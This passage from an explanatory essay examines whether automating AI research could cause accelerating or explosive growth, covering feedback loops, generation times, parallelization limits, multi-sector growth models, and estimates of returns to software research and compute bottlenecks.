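The equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that growth can reach infinity only because of this assumption. He compares the loop to a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but in AI development they may last months or years.

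Each trip round the loop adds a finite amount to what AI can do, so AI would have to go round infinitely many times to reach infinite capability by some date. This is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for all the generations to fit into a finite time.

Suppose the first trip around the loop takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and so on, with the generation time always 12 months divided by the number of the trip. Ten trips take about 35 months and a thousand take about 90, but the total has no upper limit, so infinitely many trips would take forever. If the generation time instead halves with each trip, all the trips together take 24 months, and efficiency would reach infinity in that time even if each trip added only the same fixed amount. Ord proves that efficiency can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite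 total and the gains do not, so even an enormous gain per trip isn't enough if the generation time stops shrinking.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets Ord's condition. In his model, AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so the speed reaches infinity after four years. Faster chips make the researchers think faster, so each improvement shortens the time to the next. More efficient algorithms that only let a developer run more AI researchers wouldn't have this effect.

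To see how much Ord's objection matters in practice, suppose that in the table's fastest case, with *r* at 1.5, new gains come into use only every three months, and research in between continues at the speed set by the last step. By month 93, when the original equation reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about 9,400-fold. By month 120 it has risen more than 300 million-fold. The delay removes the infinity and sets progress back by a few years, but growth still accelerates strongly.

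Ord thinks this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, is much more likely than a true singularity. He doesn't regard it as safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. He also warns that measurements over a short period can't show whether growth is heading towards infinity. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

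A fixed generation time also limits what a developer can achieve by spending more. Burtsev measures the strength of a loop by a reproduction number, *R*, which compares the extra research productivity that a gain brings with the difficulty it adds. When *R* is above 1, small gains grow from one round to the next. If each round takes a time τ, their growth rate cannot exceed ln(*R*)/τ, however many researchers or chips the developer adds. With an *R* of 1.5 and six-month rounds, a small extra gain today can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With three-month rounds, it could grow up to about fivefold. A developer that already has plenty of researchers would therefore gain more from shortening the rounds than from hiring more people.

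Ord expects the generation time to fall for a while and then reach a minimum. If each trip around the loop also improved AI by a fixed percentage, progress would accelerate while the trips got shorter, then settle into exponential growth at a much higher rate than today's. Growth would level off later, as AI approached some limit on its capabilities.

### Long training runs

Training is the main source of delay in the software loop. In the table's fastest case, the 11th doubling takes three months, about as long as a leading training run takes now. After that, algorithms would have to double in efficiency more than once during each run, so a model would be out of date before it was finished. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much such slow steps would hold back progress, but they describe two ways around the problem.

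Developers can improve a model they have already trained by training it further on new tasks or by writing better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and plan its work. Ord mentions an AI agent that redesigns its own scaffolding, a loop that could take seconds per round. He doubts that this loop would get far, because the model inside the scaffolding stays the same and the easy improvements soon run out. Further large gains would have to wait for a new model.

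Better algorithms can also shorten training. If efficiency has risen 16-fold, a developer can train a model as good as today's in about six days instead of three months. To train a better model, it has to give up some of that speedup, so shorter runs bring smaller improvements. For example, it could use a fourfold gain to improve the model and the remaining fourfold gain to finish in about three weeks.

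If developers could keep dividing their gains like this forever, the generation time would shrink towards zero and the loop would meet Ord's condition. Ord notes that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered AI systems that keep speeding up their own training, without suggesting that the process could continue indefinitely. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further research can't reduce. Nobody has established whether that minimum is weeks, days or hours, which would make a large difference under Burtsev's formula.

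### Limits on working in parallel

More chips can't remove this minimum, because many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that similar limits apply to research as a whole. A company can make twice as many goods by duplicating all its factories, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

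The standard equation allows for some duplicated work, since λ is usually below 1, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of research as the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. If these replaced 5,000 human researchers and λ were 0.6, research would become about 145 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take a year would take two and a half days.

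Trammell finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

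He calls such tools parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. In his model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. Trammell thinks laboratories used to be short of researchers more often than of ways to coordinate them, but automation could make coordination the scarcer of the two.

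If his argument is right, a loop that would otherwise accelerate may do so slowly or not at all. The table below applies his argument to the case where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Every doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the number who can usefully work at once may rise by less. The calculation assumes that this limit already applies when the loop starts.

| Rise in useful researchers per doubling of efficiency | Total elasticity | Length of 2nd doubling | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
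|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 93 months |
| 74% | 1.08 | 11.4 months | 222 months |
| 59% | 1 | 12 months | never |
| 41% | 0.9 | 12.9 months | never |

A fairly small drop, from 100% to 74%, delays the explosion by more than ten years. At 59%, growth is only exponential, and below that it slows down. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it can't be inferred from past evidence if past workforces were too small for coordination to be the main limit. So an *r* below 1 would rule out an explosion in Trammell's model too, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to expect one.

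This is a more serious challenge to the standard model than Ord's. A minimum generation time limits how fast the loop can run, but only after a long period of acceleration. Having too few ways to work in parallel could prevent that acceleration.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he gives several reasons AI researchers might avoid the worst of the problem. They can share code, experiment logs and everything they know without years of training, which could bring a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together. Each could also become more intelligent, so that progress would depend less on how many there are. And unlike human researchers, they wouldn't leave to found competing companies.

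But copies of one model also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but says today's AI teams are much less diverse.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could show how serious the limit is. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see how much that size increases. They would have to keep the time fixed because progress also slows over longer periods as the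 problem gets harder, and the two effects would be difficult to tell apart.

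## Whether the improvements must be algorithmic and made by AI

The conditions for acceleration so far assume a fixed number of chips and AI that improves the software running on them. It is tempting to conclude that speedups can compound only if AI improves algorithms. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. A speedup compounds only if its product helps to bring about the next improvement.
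2. AI speeds up research only by becoming more capable or more numerous.
3. On a fixed stock of chips, only better software can make AI more capable or more numerous.
4. Speedups in AI research therefore compound only if AI causes improvements in software.

Compounding speedups in AI research don't always need algorithmic improvements made by AI, because chips can also get better or more plentiful, and AI can help with that without improving any algorithms. The requirement nearly holds when the stock of chips is fixed.

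### Where the argument holds

Even if the chips stay the same, AI can speed up research in ways the argument doesn't cover. If AI finds a way to run experiments with half the compute, human researchers can run twice as many, even though AI systems are no more capable or numerous than before. But this is also a software improvement, so the conclusion still holds.

A developer can also get more AI workers by reassigning its chips. The developer in the earlier example, with 600 chips for experiments and 300 for inference, could double its AI workforce by moving 300 chips from experiments to inference. This would halve the number of chips it has for experiments, and moving another 300 would leave it with none.

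If each discovery made the next one much easier, human researchers could keep accelerating progress with fixed chips and no help from AI. But Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms, like studies of older industries, find this effect too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

If chips and human researchers are both fixed, continued acceleration almost certainly requires AI to contribute to better software. How hard this requirement is to meet depends on what counts as a contribution and what counts as software.

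### What AI has to contribute

AI doesn't have to invent anything. If people invent an algorithm that makes a company's AI more capable, the loop closes as long as the company uses the better AI to work on the next improvement, for example by having it run experiments.

Many improvements come from both people and AI. For example, a researcher proposes a change, AI writes the code and runs fifty tests, and the researcher interprets the results. Estimating how much sooner the improvement would have come with slightly better AI tells us more about feedback than dividing up the credit does. If coding takes a tenth of the time needed for a discovery, doubling the speed of all the coding saves only 5% of that time. AI might save far more by picking the two best of ten planned experiments, even if it writes no code.

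Cunningham and colleagues suggest using spending to estimate how much additional AI workers would raise research effort. If a developer divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI workers equals the elasticity of research effort to the number of those workers. With a share of 10%, doubling the number of AI workers would raise research effort by about 7%. They found no data on the actual share.

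AI doesn't have to do all the research either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, combine people and AI in this way:

research labour = *H*<sup>1−*f*</sup> × *Z*<sup>*f*</sup>

Here *H* is human labour, *Z* is AI labour, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI does. If *f* is 0.3, doubling AI labour raises research labour by 23%. A doubling of software efficiency then leads to *f* × *r* further doublings rather than *r*, so the software loop accelerates by itself only if *f* × *r* is above 1. AI has to do more than two thirds of the tasks if *r* is 1.5, and more than 83% if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

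Full automation is therefore not required, at least in this model. A loop that fades this year could also start to accelerate later because AI has taken over more of the tasks.

### Data and running costs

Better data, as well as better algorithms, can keep a loop going on a fixed set of chips, so "algorithmic" is too narrow a word for the improvements that can do this. AI can produce some of that data on the chips a developer already has.

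Other data has to come from outside the laboratory. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, suggest that further large advances in AI may depend on recording what people learn at work. The supply of such data grows with economic activity. A laboratory with millions of brilliant AI researchers could run short of it, and better algorithms would help only if they got more out of the same data.

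Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run trained models. This lets the same chips run more AI researchers, though it doesn't count towards algorithmic efficiency, which measures only training compute. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Three more years at that rate would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million.

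### More copies or better models

Whether a developer gains more from extra copies or from better models depends on how well extra copies can make up for lower ability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the number of AI workers by an adjustment for capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The estimates they collect imply that raising a model by one point on this index has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies of it.

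Their figures also imply that doubling training efficiency raises a model by about 4.5 points, which would be as useful as having two to four times as many copies. Doubling the efficiency of finished models gives exactly twice as many copies. If these figures are right, research effort rises in proportion to training efficiency or somewhat faster. Chan and colleagues had called the assumption that it rises in proportion questionable. But the estimated trade-off combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, so it may not hold for today's AI research.

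Better models may also be able to do things that no number of copies of a weaker model can. Trammell and Korinek point out that human research grows by adding separate brains, which communicate slowly, while an AI developer can spend its resources on one larger, well-integrated system. Doubling those resources might therefore speed up research more than doubling the number of people would. They also cite work by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues on discoveries that combine existing ideas. Ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations at once, which a larger model might be able to do.

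The average ability of human researchers appears to have fallen as research has expanded, but an AI developer can avoid such a decline by copying its best model as often as it likes. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that allowing for the decline among human researchers raises *r* for research across the economy from about one third to three fifths, which is still below 1.

### Five cases

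*People invent the algorithms and AI runs the experiments.* Suppose each discovery takes four weeks of human thought and eight weeks of experimental work, and each discovery improves AI enough to halve the experimental work. The first discovery takes 12 weeks, the next takes eight, and then six, five and four and a half. Each discovery therefore speeds up the next. But research can never become more than three times as fast unless AI also takes over some of the thinking.

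*AI only designs chips.* People write all the software, and AI helps to design chips that can run more AI. No algorithm for training or running AI has to improve. The loop could be strong, because chip research has had unusually high returns. Trammell and Korinek report that the workforce in semiconductor research has grown a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which suggests an *r* of about 5. AI would then need to do only a little over a fifth of chip research for the loop to accelerate. They add that the estimate ignores any help the chip industry got from advances in other industries, so the true figure is probably lower. Each round of the loop has to wait for factories to make the new chips.

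*Robots copy factories with unchanged technology.* Robots build more robots, chips and factories, all to existing designs. Twice as many robots with twice as many factories and materials can build about twice as much, so growth is exponential at a constant rate.

*AI earns money that buys chips.* A developer spends its revenue on chips, trains a better model with them, and earns more. AI can contribute to this loop without doing any research. Cunningham and colleagues note that such a loop bypasses algorithmic efficiency and could accelerate by itself. At constant chip prices, it accelerates only if 1% more compute brings in more than 1% more revenue.

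The investment loop seems to meet this condition only if software improvements are left out. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies increase their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. At the middle of each range, revenue has risen about 2.3-fold for every doubling of compute. But software also improved over that period. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute rose more than tenfold a year, and revenue rose only about 1.6-fold for each doubling of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite slower revenue growth, about threefold a year, which would lower this to 1.4-fold. On these figures, chips bought with revenue would keep adding to growth but would not make it accelerate without better software or cheaper chips.

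The loop may also weaken. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, extra AI workers would eventually run out of useful things to do, and another chip would earn less than it cost. Trammell and Korinek describe how ever-faster innovation could weaken the incentive to invest, because an innovator profits only until a competitor overtakes it and would have less and less time to recover each investment. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" acceleration. Research could then speed up with little effect on revenue.

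*AI only lowers the cost of inference.* In this case, AI makes finished models cheaper to run but not more capable. The developer can use the savings to run more AI researchers, who can look for further savings. This loop can accelerate if the return to research on running costs is above 1. It ends when the model runs about as efficiently as the chips allow, unless the extra researchers also find ways to make better models.

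| Case | Does AI improve AI software? | Do gains feed back? | Can growth keep accelerating with a fixed number of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent, AI runs experiments | It helps to | Yes | Not if people still have to supply every idea |
| AI only designs chips | No | Yes, once factories have made the chips | Yes, while returns to chip research stay high |
| Robots copy factories | No | Yes | No, growth is exponential at a constant rate |
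| AI revenue buys chips | No | Yes | Possible, but recent figures suggest not by itself |
| AI only lowers inference cost | Yes, but models get no better | Yes, if the extra copies do research | For a time, until running costs reach a limit |

In three of the five loops, output feeds back into the loop without AI improving any AI software, so the argument doesn't hold in general. The chip-design loop is the most serious counterexample of the three because it could accelerate as well as grow. The other two are weaker on their own, but they could still supply the software and chip-design loops with far more compute.

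### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

Trammell and Korinek contrast automating production, which lets machines copy themselves, with automating research, which lets machines improve themselves. They find that self-copying is the more dependable route to much faster economic growth, although self-improvement gets more attention.

An economy can already reinvest its output in more machines, but it can't build more workers to operate them. Each additional machine therefore adds less than the one before. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears. In the simplest version of the model, output is

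*Y* = *A* × *K*

where *K* is the number of machines and *A* is the number of machines that each can build in a year. Even if *A* never changes, output grows exponentially for as long as the owners reinvest it and nothing else runs short.

Automating research alone has less certain effects. If people still do all the production, growth explodes only if *r* is above 1. Trammell and Korinek use an *r* of about one third for the whole economy. In their model, automating research would then raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

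The transition could be much more dramatic. The human brain is estimated to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If AI software matched the brain's capability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Even a burst of research on that scale might be enough to develop machines that can take over production as well.

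When machines can both copy and improve themselves, their growth rate rises over time, even if technology improves at a constant rate. Suppose each machine can build 0.3 new machines a year at first, and better designs raise that by 10% every year. The number of machines grows by 30% in the first year, 33% in the second and 78% in the eleventh. If more machines also mean faster research, growth can accelerate even faster. Robots that copy factories could therefore start exponential growth, and fairly modest improvements to the robots could make the growth rate itself increase.

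### How weak loops can combine

An economy in which AI does research, designs chips and earns money has several of these loops running at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models how they combine. It treats the economy as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In this model, the combined loops can accelerate even if each would fade on its own.

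Their 2025 version of the model shows why. It defines AI labour as software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and their quality. Doubling any of the three doubles AI labour, which can then work on improving all three.

Suppose AI does 60% of software research, where *r* is 1, and 10% of chip research, where *r* is 5. Now suppose a developer doubles its AI labour by buying twice as many chips. The additional labour would eventually yield 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 doublings of software efficiency if it worked only on software, or 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 doublings of chip quality if it worked only on chips. In either case, the gain adds to AI labour and produces a smaller gain, and so on. The table shows how many doublings of AI labour each round adds.

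| Round | Software loop only | Chip-design loop only | Both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| All rounds | 2.5 | 2 | No limit |

Either loop fades by itself, but together they add more doublings in each round than in the one before, because better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. In round 2, the two loops would separately add 0.36 and 0.25 doublings, or 0.61 in total. Their effects on each other add another 0.6.

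The full model adds two more sectors, research on all other technology and the production of goods and services. Growth becomes explosive in the Type II sense if

*f*<sub>software</sub> + 5*f*<sub>chips</sub> + 0.5*f*<sub>other research</sub> + *f*<sub>production</sub> > 1

Each *f* is the share of that sector's tasks that AI does. The numbers in front are Davidson and colleagues' rounded 2025 estimates of how strongly automation in each sector feeds back.

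Production counts because of the investment loop. Labour receives about 60% of income in the model, so if AI does a share *f* of production, doubling AI labour raises output by 0.6*f* doublings. Firms reinvest part of the extra output in ordinary machinery, which brings the total to *f* doublings, and chip purchases rise in proportion. If AI did all production and no research, as in the case of robots copying factories, the sum would be exactly 1 and growth would be exponential. Any research by AI would then push the sum above 1.

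The four numbers add up to 7.5, so if AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, growth would become explosive at about 13%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give the same threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the 2026 model. They also find that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

In the model's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years.

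| Sector | Share done by AI | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Production | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.325 |

With these weights, the software loop alone would be exactly at the threshold. A little automation elsewhere takes it well past the threshold, and more than three quarters of that increase comes from chip research.

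### How much depends on the assumptions

The condition doesn't determine when an explosion would happen. A sum only slightly above 1 still means an eventual explosion, but according to the column, it could take many decades. To simplify the mathematics, the 2025 version also assumes that machinery and chips wear out completely in each period and that firms replace them, so it reveals little about delays in building factories.

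The result also depends on the estimated returns to research. The 2025 version lists an *r* of 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.3 for other software, and rounds the software weight to 1. The next table repeats the sum with different values, using the simulation's shares. It also includes a lower return for chip research, in case the historical estimate counts advances made elsewhere as results of that research.

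| *r* for software | Total if *r* for chips is 5 | Total if *r* for chips is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 0.825 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Chip research can make up for a slightly weak software loop, but not for a very weak one when AI does only 5% of the chip research. In the 2025 version, software research also has no separate need for compute to run experiments. If experiments limit progress on a fixed stock of chips, software could contribute much less than these values of *r* suggest.

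The model's most disputed assumption is that a very large amount of AI labour on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human labour on others. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in chip research and at first puts as much labour into each task as people do. If AI labour then rises a thousandfold, total research labour in the model rises by 41%. But if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of the model's 1, the total rises by only about 5%, and no amount of AI labour could raise it further.

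Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that bottlenecks of this kind restrain a growth explosion. In the column, Davidson and colleagues call this effect "endogenous dampening", meaning that the more AI workers there are, the less each 1% increase in their number adds. In the example, a 1% increase in AI labour at first raises research labour by 0.05%, but only by about 0.005% once AI labour has risen tenfold.

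Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but think explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. People can move from the tasks AI has learned to the remaining ones. In a task model that Trammell and Korinek describe, with the same elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machines, each halving of the share of tasks left to people quadruples what the economy can produce. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every year, output quadruples every year, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. For the growth rate to rise, automation has to speed up or reach every task.

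This matters a lot for the six-year simulation, which leaves out bottlenecks. If AI's share outside software research stayed at 5% and its labour grew tenfold, the combined contribution of the other three sectors would fall from 0.325 to about 0.03. Growth would then accelerate only if the software loop was strong enough, or very nearly strong enough, by itself.

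## How strong the software loop is on a fixed stock of chips

The evidence suggests that the software loop isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. But the data are so poor that a plausible change to a single input can reverse this result. Researchers disagree most about the return to research, *r*, and about how much progress AI researchers could make without more chips for experiments.

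### Estimates of *r* from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. It put *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists this figure alongside Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software.

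| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems. That estimate covers only the compute needed for training, but a software loop also gains from models that need less compute to run or can do new things. Forethought cites an analysis of improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. One such improvement often helped a language model in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would. Counting these gains would probably raise *r*.

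In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models as well. They measured effort by the number of published papers, partly because more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But the ranges were very wide, and taken together they included values above and below 1.

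They also tried a more direct measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from late 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute took about two thirds of research spending. With staff and compute weighted by their shares of spending, research input grew a little over threefold a year, or 1.66 doublings. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 1.58 doublings. Dividing 1.58 by 1.66 gives an *r* of about 0.95, just below the threshold.

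### Why past data give such a wide range

Measuring effort is difficult because ideas move between fields. Papers on language processing don't include all the research that language models use. The transformer, for example, relies on connections that let information skip layers of the network, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and chips also leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

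Progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent data, such as the long record of chess programs' ratings, as the exception in software research. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, which they had to assume was constant. They think the evidence for that assumption is weak, because the arrival of reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before they answer) may have sped up progress. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute would be about 2 instead of 0.95.

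Another problem is that people mostly estimate *r* for fields where software has improved a lot. Forethought cites a study of many classes of algorithm over several decades. On very large datasets, nearly half of the classes hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. If AI research moved to a very different kind of system, its past rate of improvement might not carry over.

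### Whether AI researchers need more experiments

An *r* estimated from history describes what happens when research input as a whole doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour can grow but the compute available for experiments stays the same. AI researchers might then have far more ideas than they could test.

Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this. Since compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, they assume 1% more labour raises research input by only a third of 1%. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research input by 26%, and *r* falls to a third of its former value.

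The table applies this correction to the estimate based on OpenAI. It keeps the growth of research input the same and varies only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, across Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if all research inputs grow | *r* if only AI labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

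After the correction, *r* stays above 1 only near the top of Ho's range. The estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would fall below 0.5. The software loop would then fade unless developers kept adding chips.

But the correction assumes a particular value for how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, extra researchers always help, but each one adds less. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments, for example by designing them better or choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up research only to a certain point.

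The next table shows how much total research effort rises when AI labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed. The two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
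| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example, corresponding to a σ of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI speeds up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress takes about 12 days. A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not necessarily a huge speedup. If σ is 0.5, however, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort.

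### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure σ at leading AI developers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During that period, chips were becoming much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If developers respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace compute.

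They then repeated the analysis with a different measure of compute, the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its best model, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

The results differ because models grew so much over the period. Suppose a developer starts with 100 chips for training its best model and 100 for research, and later has 1,000 for each. Its research compute has risen tenfold, but it can still run only one full-size experiment at a time. If the price of a chip has meanwhile fallen to a fifth, a full-size experiment costs twice as much, because it needs ten times as many chips. Depending on whether compute or full-size experiments are the right measure, the developer has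 bought either far more of something that became cheaper or no more of something that became more expensive.

The choice of measure determines whether a software explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model. If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction. If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that people could cause an explosion without AI, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

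Both estimates are open to doubt. Whitfill and Wu have better data for raw compute. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it changes the estimate completely.

The estimate for large experiments has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every developer's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This makes the number of large experiments the same every year, although the analysis is meant to measure how developers changed that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

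They checked both results by leaving out some years, using only DeepMind's data and calculating costs in other ways, and describe the results as similar each time. But one alternative way of calculating the price of compute lowered the estimate for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, so even this version might not allow an explosion. With only 27 observations from four companies, we can't tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

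### Ways to get more from each experiment

The bottleneck would be less severe if researchers could predict the results of large experiments from small ones. The developer in the earlier example, with 600 chips for experiments and 100 for training, can run only six full-size experiments per model. If experiments a hundredth of that size were as informative, it could run 600. Such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, because people benefit from it too. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

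Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought points out that this has happened before, and thinks a software explosion may be possible even with fixed compute. Suppose the same developer uses part of a 16-fold efficiency gain to improve its model and the rest to cut the chips needed to train it from 100 to 25. Its 600 experiment chips could then run 24 full-size experiments instead of six.

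The best way to measure the bottleneck is to vary the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, but developers could vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If their answers averaged 5%, 10% and 80%, for example, more researchers would clearly do little without more compute, and vice versa. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, experiments wouldn't be much of a bottleneck.

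### Algorithms that only help on bigger computers

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the models a developer can train, and some algorithms bring large gains only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, report that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, those rates give gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. If progress on a fixed stock of chips were as slow as it has been for small models, the *r* of 0.95 from OpenAI's data would fall to about 0.35, before any correction for experiments.

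The usual model of AI progress ignores this problem. It says that capability *C* equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute:

*C* = *A* × *T*

Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative in which algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to use them:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. The numbers in the table are arbitrary units.

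| Training compute (*T*) | Algorithms (*A*) | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed at 100, capability in the extreme model can't rise above 10,000. Improving the algorithms from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference at first. But if the developer then doubles its compute, capability rises fourfold, because the developer can also use more of the algorithmic improvement it already has. Under these conditions, AI researchers could build up a large stock of algorithms that raise capability only when more chips arrive. The software loop would stall without more chips, but each additional chip would become more valuable.

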